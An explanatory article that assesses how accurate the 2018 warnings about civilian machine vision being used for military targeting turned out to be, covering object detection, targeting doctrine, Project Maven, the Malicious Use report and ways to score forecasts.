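# How accurate were the 2018 warnings that civilian machine vision would be used for military targeting?

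## What is machine vision, and what does it do in targeting?

Machine vision is software that interprets images or video. People use it to sort holiday photographs, check X-rays and keep cars away from pedestrians, and armed forces use it to find things to attack. Around 2018, some researchers, technology workers and policy analysts warned that image recognition built for civilian purposes would be used to choose military targets. Whether they were right depends largely on what "choose" means, because the same software can do different jobs in an attack, some of which long predate the warnings.

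### From an image to a list of boxes

The most relevant kind of machine vision here is the object detector, which takes one image or video frame and returns a list. Each entry has a box around part of the image, a label for what the box contains, and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. On their web page *YOLO*, Redmon and Farhadi (2018) show their free detector identifying a dog (99%), a truck (93%) and a bicycle (99%) in a single snapshot. The program hides any box that scores below 0.25. Setting that cut-off to zero displays every candidate, which Redmon and Farhadi call "obviously not super useful".

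The confidence score helps a user decide which boxes to keep, but a high score doesn't guarantee that a detection is correct. *Towards Open World Detection* (Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan, 2025), a survey of the field, discusses how models can give confident but wrong answers on images unlike anything in their training data. For example, a detector trained only on images of trucks in summer may give high scores to false detections in snow.

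A modern detector uses a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers, or weights. Developers train it on images in which people have drawn boxes around the objects. They repeatedly compare the network's boxes with the human ones and adjust the weights to shrink the difference.

Doing this from scratch takes an enormous number of labeled images, so developers usually start from a pretrained model, one already trained on a large general collection. Redmon and Farhadi started from weights trained on ImageNet, a public collection of labeled photographs of everyday things. Much of what a network learns from such photographs (edges, textures, the look of a wheel) is also useful for other pictures.

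Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained model to a new task by training it further on a smaller set of examples. A model that can already tell trucks from buses needs far fewer pictures than an untrained model to learn to tell one make of truck from another. This is the main reason civilian models interest armies, which can skip the expensive general training and supply only their own examples.

### How accuracy scores work, and what they leave out

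Suppose four trucks appear in a batch of road-camera photographs, and a detector returns five boxes labelled "truck". From most to least confident, the boxes contain a truck, a second truck, a bus shelter, a third truck and a shadow. Precision, the share of boxes that are right, is three out of five, or 60%. Recall, the share of real trucks found, is three out of four, or 75%. Keeping only the two most confident boxes would raise precision to 100% but lower recall to 50%.

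Every detector has this trade-off, and the usual accuracy score, average precision, is meant to summarize it. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, explain average precision as the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall at every possible cut-off. In the example, the detector finds the first and second trucks at 100% precision and the third at 75%. It never finds the fourth, which counts as zero, so its average precision is about 69%. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the average of these scores across all kinds of object. If the same detector scored 91% on cars and 50% on bicycles, its mAP would be 70%, a respectable figure that hides its poor performance on bicycles.

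Scores from different sources are not always directly comparable, because tests differ in how much a predicted box must overlap the true one to count as correct. The widely used COCO test averages scores over ten thresholds, from 50% to 95% overlap, according to *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018). The 57.9% that Redmon and Farhadi reported in 2018 used only the 50% threshold.

The gap between any test score and performance in the field is larger. In a hypothetical survey of 100,000 image tiles, only 100 contain a truck. A detector that finds 90 of those trucks and puts a false box on 1% of the empty tiles will also raise 999 false alarms, so its precision, the share of its detections that are correct, will be about 8%. On a test set in which half the tiles held trucks, the same detector's precision would be nearly 99%. Precision falls when targets are rare, and most of what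 a military drone films is not a target.

A label also doesn't settle whether anyone may lawfully attack the object. A tank is a military objective by its nature, but a pickup truck becomes one through its use. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that such cases depend on contextual cues that general target profiles capture badly. People are even harder to judge, because a fighter who surrenders or falls wounded gains protection at once, while the image may barely change.

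### The steps of an attack

American forces attack a newly found target in six steps, which the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* calls find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. This means somebody finds an object, identifies it, keeps it in view, decides whether to attack it, strikes, and checks the result.

Finding produces only a possible target, which staff nominate for closer study. They then use sensors to establish what it is and exactly where. If they lose track of it, they may have to identify it again. The decision comes at the fourth step, when staff check the object against the rules of engagement, the law of war, the list of places that nobody may strike and an estimate of the harm to people and property nearby. They also match a weapon to the target and obtain approval. The Air Force says this can be the longest step because there are so many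 requirements to satisfy. To carry out the strike, staff confirm that the target is hostile and send the order to whoever operates the weapon.

The Air Force prepares planned strikes over roughly three to four days, but a fleeting target may leave only minutes to act. Air Force doctrine then calls for doing the steps at the same time where possible. If the aircraft that finds the target is armed, finding and identifying can almost merge, and approval can take less time too. So the process was already being shortened somewhat without object detectors.

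### Target nomination, terminal guidance and autonomous target selection

Machine vision can enter the sequence early, late, or across nearly the whole of it.

Target nomination is part of finding and identifying targets. Software searches video or satellite images and proposes possible targets, and a person accepts or rejects them. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme begun in April 2017 to apply AI to drone video, started with this stage. The person can have less control than this suggests. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian investigation of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, summarises a 2025 study by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The study noted that a person may take the final decision when the software has already picked the candidates. The faster the proposals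 arrive, the less time anyone has to check each one.

Terminal guidance begins after a person has looked at a particular target and chosen it. For example, an operator marks a vehicle on a screen, and software steers the weapon over the last stretch, following the vehicle if it moves and continuing if jamming cuts the radio link. The software may well still hit the wrong thing.

With autonomous target selection, no person chooses the specific target. Someone launches the weapon towards an area, and it finds and attacks an object that matches a general description. The user has to make any judgement before launch, when, as the ICRC stresses, they cannot know what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where. Such weapons do not need cameras or AI. The ICRC counts mines among them, and Israel's Harpy drone has attacked radar transmitters on its own since the early 1990s.

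Official definitions draw roughly the same boundary. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, defines a weapon as autonomous only if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It uses "semi-autonomous" for weapons that cue targets to an operator or home in on a target the operator picked. The ICRC likewise excludes locking on to pre-defined targets from its definition, and it treats computer aids to human decisions separately.

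Under the Pentagon's definition, though, an operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A weapon that then attacks tanks in that formation still counts as semi-autonomous, even if no person chose the individual tanks. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) raises the case in which the formation scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear under the directive whether the drones may then hunt for the individual tanks. The directive's wording may also change, since a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

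These distinctions affect which warnings a piece of evidence supports. A contract for software that marks vehicles in drone video is evidence for a warning about target nomination, but very little evidence for one about weapons that select their own targets. A camera, a small computer and a detector recovered from a drone's wreckage could have been used for either terminal guidance or autonomous target selection. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN argue that existing hardware and software already allow the step from the first to the second. If they are right, parts alone cannot show which one a drone used, and one also needs evidence of how its operators used it.

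That evidence is often in dispute. The American company Anduril makes two drones, the Altius 600 and 700, that can carry out a whole mission without help, but its chief executive described an operator making the final decision on each attack. After a 2021 United Nations report described attacks in Libya by the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, without a data link to an operator, some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, which its manufacturer denies. Just Security uses both cases to distinguish what a weapon can do from what its users let it do.

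### Image guidance before civilian machine vision

Weapons that home in on targets are much older than object detectors. The American Mk-24 torpedo "Fido", which first saw combat in May 1943, located German submarines by sound and followed them, according to a 2021 report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Guidance by camera image became widespread some decades later, and the best example is the Tomahawk cruise missile.

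Carr and Sobek (1980), in *Digital Scene Matching Area Correlator (DSMAC)*, described a system that guides a missile by comparing views of the ground. Engineers designed it in the late 1970s, and Tomahawks carried it in the 1980s. Irani and Christ explain how it worked in *Image Processing for Tomahawk Scene Matching* (1994). A Tomahawk estimates its position from its own motion, and the errors grow as it flies. To correct them, DSMAC used a reconnaissance image of a place along the route, often weeks or months old, which analysts had reduced to a coarse pattern of light and dark cells. As the missile neared that place, its video camera took a quick series of frames, and the onboard electronics reduced them in the same way. The system then compared each frame with the stored pattern at every possible position and counted the cells that agreed. The best match gave the missile's location.

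Chance matches could mislead the system, so an early version accepted a position fix only if at least two out of three frames agreed with the missile's known motion. The images were coarse partly by design, because shadows move and leaves fall between the reconnaissance flight and the strike, and fine detail rarely helped the match. American planners relied on the system for strikes against Iraq in the Gulf War.

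DSMAC established where the missile was, but it did not recognise objects, and people had chosen the target long before launch. The system could not have told whether a bus was standing at the aim point. Its nearest relative among the modern uses is terminal guidance, though the resemblance is partial because DSMAC matched places and could not follow a moving vehicle. A 2018 warning that armies would guide weapons by camera would therefore have come decades late, but recognising kinds of objects, cheaply and on small weapons, was a newer prospect.

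According to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, the equivalent system in Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile uses an Intel i386 processor, a 1980s design, in a unit weighing about 20 kg. A computer the size of a credit card can now do that kind of work.

### What changed after 2012

DSMAC was a military product throughout. A Navy centre in Indianapolis invented it, the contractor McDonnell Douglas repackaged it, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory improved it. Object recognition developed differently. For years, researchers designed by hand the visual features their programs looked for, and progress was slow. In 2012, a neural network built by three University of Toronto researchers won the annual ImageNet contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Neural networks were soon applied to object detection too. *Scalable Object Detection using Deep Neural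 Networks* (2013) presents a network that produces boxes with confidence scores directly, and Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan date the field's move from hand-made features to deep learning to 2014.

Large public image sets sped this up by giving everyone training data and a common test. Universities ran the early ones, and later Microsoft backed COCO and Google backed Open Images. Researchers also gave away their programs. By 2018 anyone could download Redmon and Farhadi's trained detector, a 237-megabyte file, and run it at 30 images a second on a single graphics card. They reported that it was more than a thousand times as fast as R-CNN, one of the first neural-network detectors.

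It is hard to establish how far this put civilians ahead of military laboratories, because secret research does not enter public contests. But the published methods, image sets and free software came largely from universities and technology companies, and the Pentagon turned to such companies for Project Maven.

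## What did people warn of around 2018?

Around 2018, people who warned about military uses of machine vision made forecasts, moral objections, or both. The main forecasts came from a long study of malicious uses of AI, which had twenty-six authors, and, a little earlier, from the policy analysts Greg Allen and Taniel Chan. Redmon and Farhadi, who built the free detector described in the previous section, made a moral appeal and forecast hardly anything. The Google employees who protested against Project Maven made both forecasts and moral objections, as did the academics who backed them and the signatories of a 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons. Later events can prove only forecasts false, so anyone checking the warnings has to separate the forecasts from the moral objections.

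### Forerunners, 2015 to 2017

In July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, researchers announced an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The first signatories included over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people (Tegmark, 2015, *Open letter on AI weapons*). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, said in its *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) that such weapons would be feasible, "practically if not legally", within "years, not decades".

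The signatories were warning about weapons that select their own targets, such as an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain criteria and kills them. They excluded cruise missiles, and drones whose pilots make all the targeting decisions. They expected autonomous weapons to spread because, unlike nuclear bombs, they need no rare or expensive material. They thought every significant military power could mass-produce them, so they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and it was "only a matter of time" before terrorists and dictators got hold of them. If any major power pushed ahead with developing them, the signatories considered a global arms race "virtually inevitable". They didn't discuss where the software would come from. Their claim that such weapons were "feasible within years" could be true even if nobody ever fielded one.

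In *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (July 2017), Allen and Chan thought that AI might eventually matter to national security as much as nuclear weapons or aircraft had, and that existing machine learning could already automate laborious work such as studying satellite images. The second claim is the closest any forerunner came to forecasting target nomination, but it was a fairly safe one, because the Pentagon had started Project Maven three months earlier. Allen, then at CNAS, didn't expect moral scruples to hold armies back. "Some technologies are so powerful as to be irresistible," he told Simonite (2017) in a Wired article, *AI Could Revolutionize War as much as Nukes*. The article opens with the precedent of aircraft, whose military use the great powers banned in 1899. They let the ban lapse five years later, and aircraft killed great numbers of people in the First World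 War.

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018), a briefing for American legislators with the same title as Allen and Chan's report, found that only a small number of analysts expected AI to have minimal impact on combat. More expected at least gradual change and perhaps a revolution. The forecast that armies would use AI in some way was therefore close to conventional wisdom by April 2018, so the warnings are more informative where they were specific about who would use it, how and when.

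In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, released *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film warning of drones that use cameras and face recognition to find and kill particular people. The drones are palm-sized and attack in swarms, and each kills one person with a small explosive charge. The victims include politicians and students, and nobody knows who sent the drones. Russell then appears as himself and says that building such drones would only require combining and miniaturising existing technology.

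Paul Scharre, an analyst at CNAS who had worked on the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, replied the following month in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* with "Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'". He agreed that somebody could build a small drone of this kind but found the rest of the plot implausible. He argued that governments would have to mass-produce the drones as weapons of mass killing and then fail to keep them from terrorists, who would have to coordinate a huge attack. Nobody could have developed a defence, although something as simple as chicken wire can stop a drone that size. Russell and colleagues disputed all this in the same magazine a few weeks later. The two sides disagreed mostly about factories, smuggling and defences, and were much closer on whether recognition software could do what the plot required.

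### *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*

Scharre and Allen both helped write the most detailed warning of the period, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018). It drew on a workshop held in Oxford a year earlier with experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Much of the report concerns hacking and propaganda, and machine vision comes up mainly in its discussion of physical attacks.

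*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) sets a time limit on its forecasts, which is rare in this literature. It considers only AI that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or that was plausible within five years, so its forecasts run to early 2023. It is also limited to people or organisations that use AI to undermine someone else's security. It leaves out the dangers that arise when non-malicious actors compete, including wars that escalate because autonomous weapons act ever faster, though it calls such threats "real, important, and urgent".

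"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) is mostly about terrorists, criminals and repressive governments, though its definition of malicious use is loose enough to include an army using an object detector against an enemy army. Its discussion of ordinary military use follows from its general points about the technology, above all that AI is dual-use. It argues that a drone that delivers parcels autonomously need not differ much from one that delivers explosives, and that the ability to recognise faces and navigate could be used in autonomous weapons.

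**Diffusion.** They expected AI to spread quickly because software travels more easily than hardware, and they thought it would probably be difficult to stop a particular development from spreading. Attackers might struggle to afford powerful computers or drones, but researchers usually published their findings and often their code. Other people reproduced many new algorithms "in a matter of days or weeks".

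This argument is strong on access to the technology but weaker on its military use. A graduate student who reproduces an algorithm in two weeks has a program that runs on a desktop computer and does well on a standard test. A weapon also needs a suitable airframe, training images of the right targets, and soldiers who trust it. Brundage and colleagues did not estimate how long it would take to meet those needs.

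*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was more concrete about physical attacks. It described the software an attacker would need as "increasingly mature" and said that anyone could easily find open-source programs for detecting faces, for navigation and planning, and for coordinating swarms, as well as many free frameworks for computer vision. These claims were about 2018 itself, so they could be checked at the time. They were plainly right about vision, as Redmon and Farhadi's free detector shows. However, face detection only finds that a picture contains a face, and identifying the person takes a further step.

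One scenario in "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" is the "terrorist repurposing of commercial AI systems", such as using drones or self-driving cars to deliver explosives or cause crashes. In the accompanying short story, someone buys an office-cleaning robot with cash, hides a bomb inside and lets it join the identical robots that clean a German ministry. It sweeps the corridors until it recognizes the finance minister through its camera, then drives up to her and explodes. The police trace the robot to a shop in Potsdam but get no further.

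*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* noted that groups such as the Islamic State and Hamas were already using drones in attacks, but that those drones had no automation. It warned that AI would let one person launch many drones at once and would lower the skill an attacker needed. It also described swarms that used face recognition to kill chosen members of a crowd, much like the plot of *Slaughterbots*. Scharre had called the film implausible two months before the study he co-wrote appeared, though the study said only that such a swarm "might be" an example of finely targeted attacks.

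*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) predicted that in the near term "we can expect a growing gap between attack capabilities and ...", because hardware and software for attacks were spreading widely and getting cheaper, while defences such as radar, nets and lasers were expensive or labour-intensive. A company like Google can protect hundreds of millions of internet users with a single spam filter, but a drone can strike anywhere, and most places have no protection against one.

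They expected the gap to be widest outside heavily guarded sites such as airports and military bases. They also expected armies and police forces to keep their advantage in resources over everyone else. So the prediction is mainly about small groups attacking poorly defended targets. A front line where both armies spend heavily on jammers and interceptors is only a partial test of it.

The passage that now looks most relevant to the battlefield is one sentence in a ninety-odd-page document. Discussing attacks that humans could not control by hand, Brundage and colleagues noted that there is sometimes no reliable communication channel, as happens underwater and near signal jammers, "two domains where autonomous vehicles may be deployed". Jamming gives any army a reason to automate, even if it doesn't want to take humans out of decisions.

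The sentence barely qualifies as a forecast, since it uses "may", gives no date, and does not distinguish terminal guidance from autonomous target selection. But it correctly identifies the pressure, which requires no malice.

**Points of control.** They also asked who might be able to slow this down, and one answer was drone makers. The Chinese company DJI held about 70% of the world market for consumer drones, which made hardware easier to govern than software. They warned that this might not last, as growing demand could bring in more manufacturers. While there were only a few, regulators could require them to make their drones harder to hack or modify, and could restrict sales as some countries restrict guns.

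The other proposed safeguard relied on cloud companies. Large trained image classifiers were expensive to make, and some existed only on big companies' computers, where attackers might be tempted to build on them. Under what the paper called central access licensing, customers send their data to the company's service and get results back without receiving the model. The company can limit how fast they use it, forbid harmful uses in its terms and take violators to court. The paper acknowledged that a determined customer can reconstruct a copy of a model by sending it many queries and studying the answers, and that the arrangement concentrates power in a few companies. Some people at the Oxford workshop considered this concentration of power the biggest danger.

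The cloud idea also works only while free models lag behind. Two months later, Redmon and Farhadi released a free detector that matched a leading rival on the older, more lenient accuracy test in about a quarter of the time, although it did noticeably worse on the stricter one. Brundage and colleagues thought efforts to limit the spread of code were unlikely to succeed fully on their own, but they expected governments and developers to impose more restrictions as the dual-use problem became obvious.

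The authors did not present their scenarios, including the cleaning robot, as "definitive forecasts". They wrote that some might not be technically possible in five years, and that others might never happen even if they were possible. They reported that they still disagreed with each other on many points, and they thought it impossible to make any confident long-term prediction. They were also cautious about AI progress, noting that much of robotics had changed far less than image recognition over the previous decade.

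That disclaimer covers only the scenarios. Elsewhere, the paper uses "we expect" and "we can expect" fairly often. For instance, it expected attackers' ability to do harm with digital and robotic systems to increase significantly if open publication continued for another five years. It would have counted heavily against the paper if defences had become cheaper than attacks by 2023, but it counts very little if no robot ever assassinates a minister.

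### A question from the makers of the detector

In April 2018, Redmon and Farhadi presented a new version of their detector in *YOLOv3*, a jokey technical report. After explaining how it predicts boxes, they asked what people were going to do with such detectors. They noted that many researchers in the field worked at Google and Facebook, and that the other big funder of vision research was the military, which they sarcastically said had never killed lots of people with new technology. A footnote discloses that the Office of Naval Research and Google had funded the work.

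In the 2018 paper "YOLOv3: An Incremental Improvement", Joseph Redmon and Ali Farhadi hoped that most people were using computer vision for pleasant things, such as counting zebras in a national park. But they wrote that some uses were already questionable, and that researchers had "a responsibility to at least consider the harm our work might be doing". This was a moral appeal from people who knew the technology unusually well, and it contained no forecast. Its two factual claims, that the military was paying for vision research and that some people were using it badly, were about the present. The paper also pointed readers to the code, which sits awkwardly with its warning. Redmon later gave up vision research over these concerns.

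### The dispute over Google's contract

In March 2018, Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* revealed that Google was working on Project Maven. The Pentagon wanted software to find up to 38 kinds of object in drone video, because its drones recorded far more than its analysts could watch. Google defended the work as a pilot project. A spokesperson said the company was providing parts of TensorFlow, its free, open-source machine-learning software, to help recognise objects in unclassified data, and that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only".

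Human review limited the software to nominating targets, and the use of unclassified data suggested that Google was at some distance from live operations. The open-source part of Google's defence was perhaps the most interesting, because it implies that the Pentagon could have used TensorFlow without asking Google. If so, withdrawing would have achieved little, and Brundage and colleagues were right that software is hard to contain.

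Google's own staff were not reassured, and by early April more than 3,100 of them had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to The New York Times. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reproduces the letter, which opens with the moral position that Google "should not be in the business of war". The employees demanded that Google cancel the project and promise never to build warfare technology, and they rejected the excuse that Microsoft and Amazon were also taking part.

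Google employees made their forecast in reply to Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, who had promised that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. They answered that her promise excluded only "a narrow set of direct applications", and that once the military had the technology, "it could easily be used to assist in these tasks". They described this as a possibility and gave no date or mechanism. They sounded most certain about the effect on Google, predicting that the contract would irreparably damage its brand and its ability to compete for talent.

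The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group outside Google, criticized the word "non-offensive." It wrote that month that, according to public information, Google's systems would flag people or objects for human review, and that missile strikes on them would follow in some cases. It also suspected that Google was lending engineers and expertise along with the free software. EFF said too few details were public for a definite judgement. Its reasoning still holds up well, because software that helps find targets contributes to a strike even if a person makes every later decision. "Non-offensive" was accurate only if "offensive" referred to just the final steps of an attack.

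In mid-May more than a thousand academics and researchers also signed an open letter urging Google to drop its military contract. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners who want limits on military robots, published the letter. The signatories included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and by 25 June they numbered 1,179. The Register's *Boffins urge Google to drop military contract after employees resign* (2018) reported the letter alongside Google's denials.

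Project Maven's software labels objects for human analysts. ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Google Employees* warned that as commanders come to see the software as reliable, "it will be tempting to attenuate or even remove human review". According to the news site Defense One, the Pentagon already planned to put image analysis on board drones, including armed ones. From there, the signatories wrote, it is "just a short step" to authorising drones to kill without human supervision.

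Of all the warnings, this one is the most informative about how target nomination could turn into autonomous target selection, but it is also the most uncertain. The hardware plan was a reported fact, and the software was already in trials on a small surveillance drone in the Middle East. But even if the software improved and came to be trusted, commanders, lawyers and ministers would still have to decide to drop the human check. The signatories gave no reason why those people would give in to temptation, and no date by which they might. They did allow for a gradual version, in which the person stays but checks less, which could happen without anybody deciding it.

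They also objected on moral and legal grounds, saying that Google was becoming implicated in targeted killings of doubtful legality, and called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons. They worried that Google might one day combine its users' personal data with military surveillance, though this concern had little to do with machine vision.

American officials countered that better recognition would spare civilians. The United States government made this case in March 2018 in *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. It argued that such technology could help commanders avoid harming civilians and civilian buildings by making them more aware of both. The Pentagon made the same argument in its 2018 AI strategy and published a summary of the strategy in February 2019.

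This argument is convincing for one sort of mistake. If an analyst overlooks the children beside a truck, software that marks every person in the frame might save their lives. The academics were thinking of a different sort. In so-called signature strikes, American forces attacked people whose identity they did not know, because long surveillance suggested that they behaved like militants. The academics also complained that officials indiscriminately counted adult men as militants. Even a perfect detector would not change that rule. They wrote that such problems "cannot be reduced to the accuracy of image analysis algorithms".

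Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, also hoped the software would eventually let one analyst do two or three times as much work (Vanian 2018, *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance*). Analysts could use the time saved to check each possible target more carefully, or to go through two or three times as many.

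## How can a warning be scored?

The 2018 warnings about machine vision are harder to score than weather forecasts. When a forecaster gives tomorrow a 70% chance of rain, the outcome is known by the next evening, and after a few hundred such forecasts anyone can check whether it rained on about 70% of those days. The warnings came only once, and nearly all of them lacked a date or a probability.

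### Why warnings are hard to score

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, required forecasts to have a clear time frame and excluded those that relied on words like "perhaps". Most of the 2018 warnings would fail that test. The Google employees, for example, wrote only that the military "could" use their technology to help launch weapons.

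In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), U.S. Army scientists Kott and Perconti removed the hedges from forecasts. If an author had written that a technology might be available by 2020 given enough progress, they rewrote it to say that the technology would be available by 2020. This makes a forecast checkable, but it also makes a cautious author look confident, which gives the author too much credit if the technology arrives and too much blame if it doesn't.

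A warning may also prevent what it describes. The Defense Post's *The Warning Dilemma* gives the example of officials who hear that terrorists plan to attack a concert. They send extra police, and nothing happens. The police may have scared the attackers off, or there may never have been a plot. Brundage and colleagues created the same difficulty when they described the attacks to expect "if adequate defenses are not developed" and then recommended ways to develop them. A warning can also encourage what it describes, because a general who hears that his rivals will soon have a weapon may want it more.

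A warning can only have prevented what it predicted if the prediction turned out false. Even then, the warner deserves credit only when there is evidence that somebody acted on the warning and that the action helped prevent the outcome. For example, a company's refusal to sell software to an army would count only if the army went without the software, rather than getting it from another supplier. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, likewise argues against sorting warnings into plain successes and failures.

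Some warnings are easy to get right because they describe what is already happening. In 1964, forecasters predicted that by 1984 soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon that one person could carry. Mullins's researchers pointed out that the bazooka had arrived by 1942, and assumed they had misread the forecast. Brundage and colleagues admitted that some of their scenarios were "already occurring in limited form". Very conservative predictions can also score well, which is mostly how Luu explains the economist Bryan Caplan's perfect score in *Futurist predictions*.

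### Eight claims to check

The eight test claims below restate the main warnings as definite predictions. Brundage and colleagues looked five years ahead, so claims based on their warnings were due by early 2023. The others had no deadline, and December 2026 is the latest date at which they can be checked. Kott and Perconti let their assessors give partly correct forecasts a quarter, half or three-quarters of a mark, and the same scale makes sense here for claims that came true late or in a weaker form.

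The first claim is that militaries adopt civilian vision software to analyse surveillance images. It is true if an armed force regularly uses software from a civilian company or public project, outside trials, to find objects in drone or satellite images. Another pilot project would be weak evidence, because Project Maven began before the warnings.

Claim 2 is that arms makers or soldiers build open-source vision tools into weapons. It is true if a publicly released detector, or a fine-tuned version of one, has run on a weapon in combat. Finding a consumer computer in a weapon's wreckage doesn't prove the claim, because the computer can also run private software.

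Claim 3 is that the capability spreads quickly beyond the leading militaries. Nobody in 2018 said what "quickly" would mean for an army. One reasonable test is whether forces outside the United States, China, Russia and Israel were using vision-guided weapons or target-finding software in combat by early 2023. If they started later, but by December 2026, the claim is half true.

Claim 4 is that image analysis made for analysts would come to be used to nominate targets. It is true if staff have proposed targets using software that began as a way to sort images. Software built for targeting from the start doesn't count, because the academics who wrote to Google were worried about analysis tools drifting into targeting.

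Claim 5 is that human review of strikes weakens or disappears. Review has disappeared if a weapon has attacked something that no person chose. Weakening is harder to show, because it requires comparing review before and after the software arrived. For example, officers might have spent less time on each target, or commanders might have dropped a check they used to require. A short review alone doesn't show weakening, since officers also rushed strikes before object detectors existed.

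Claim 6 is that terrorists or small groups use vision-guided autonomous attacks. It is true if a group outside any state's forces has carried out an attack in which software picked the target through a camera, and half true if the software only guided the final approach. Drones that a person steers by video, or that fly to fixed coordinates, don't count.

Claim 7 is that attack outpaces defence in the near term. It is true if, up to early 2023, the ability to hit poorly protected places with drones improved faster than the ability to stop them. The most useful measures are the share of drones that get through and the cost of stopping a drone compared with the cost of sending it. The claim could come true because of cheap drones with human pilots, in which case it would be weak evidence about machine vision.

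Claim 8 is that cloud companies and hardware makers can serve as points of control. The word "can" makes this nearly impossible to disprove, because a single refusal shows that a company can refuse. A stricter test is whether any company's restrictions have left an armed force or group unable to use machine vision for, say, a year.

### The Brier score

The usual way to score forecasts with probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

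Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave to each event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

In an invented example, six of the eight claims come true and a forecaster gave every claim a probability of 0.8. Each true claim adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each false one adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The total is 1.52, and dividing by eight gives 0.19. Somebody who knew nothing and gave every claim 0.5 would score 0.25, so the first forecaster did only a little better. A third forecaster, who gave 0.9 to the six claims that came true and 0.2 to the other two, would score about 0.02. Forecasters get better Brier scores by telling likely claims from unlikely ones than by being equally pessimistic about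 all of them.

The result also depends on a single claim. The table, again with invented numbers, shows the score of a forecaster who gives all eight claims the same probability.

| Probability given to every claim | Score if six come true | Score if five come true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

If one more claim fails, the forecaster who said 0.8 scores worse than the one who knew nothing. Eight claims are too few for a reliable score, and they overlap. For example, claim 4 can hardly be true unless claim 1 is.

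The table can also represent one forecaster whose words readers convert into different probabilities. In 1951 the CIA warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union would attack Yugoslavia within the year. Collins recounts in *Words of estimative probability* that Sherman Kent, who helped run the office responsible, took this to mean about 65%, while his colleagues' interpretations ranged from 20% to 80%. If a warner had called each of the eight claims a "serious possibility" and six came true, the warner's score would be 0.49 at 20% and 0.19 at 80%.

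Larger studies have found the same confusion. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues showed 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities words such as "likely" meant. On average, the answers overlapped with the official definitions by 32%. Printing the official range beside the word raised the overlap, but only to 66%. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, asked over 5,000 people to compare phrases, and they split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more likely. According to *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, pundits like such words because they can claim credit if the event happens and avoid blame if it doesn't.

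Nobody can calculate a genuine Brier score for the 2018 warnings, but we can judge each claim as true, partly true or false, and ask how surprising the result is.

### How often do technology forecasts come true?

Whether six out of eight would be impressive depends on how often such forecasts come true anyway. Kott and Perconti's figure is the most relevant because they studied military technology. They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged the forecasts, with at least four judging each one. A technology counted as available if any developed country had tested a complete system, put one on sale or used one, even experimentally.

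The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about sensing, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for those about weapons, vehicles and protection. Some forecasts contradicted each other, such as one author's prediction of an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft and another's that no such guns would be available on ground or air platforms. The list also included a 1996 magazine forecast of loitering munitions that would home in on tanks by themselves, so the basic idea predated the 2018 warnings by over twenty years.

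The 0.76 is probably too generous a standard for the warnings. The 2018 warnings were largely about use, but Kott and Perconti deliberately ignored whether anyone used a technology in war, because they thought that depended on politics. They also didn't count technologies the forecasters had missed, which they admit may be "a far more profound limitation" than the others. The eight claims have the same gap, since they come from what people did foresee.

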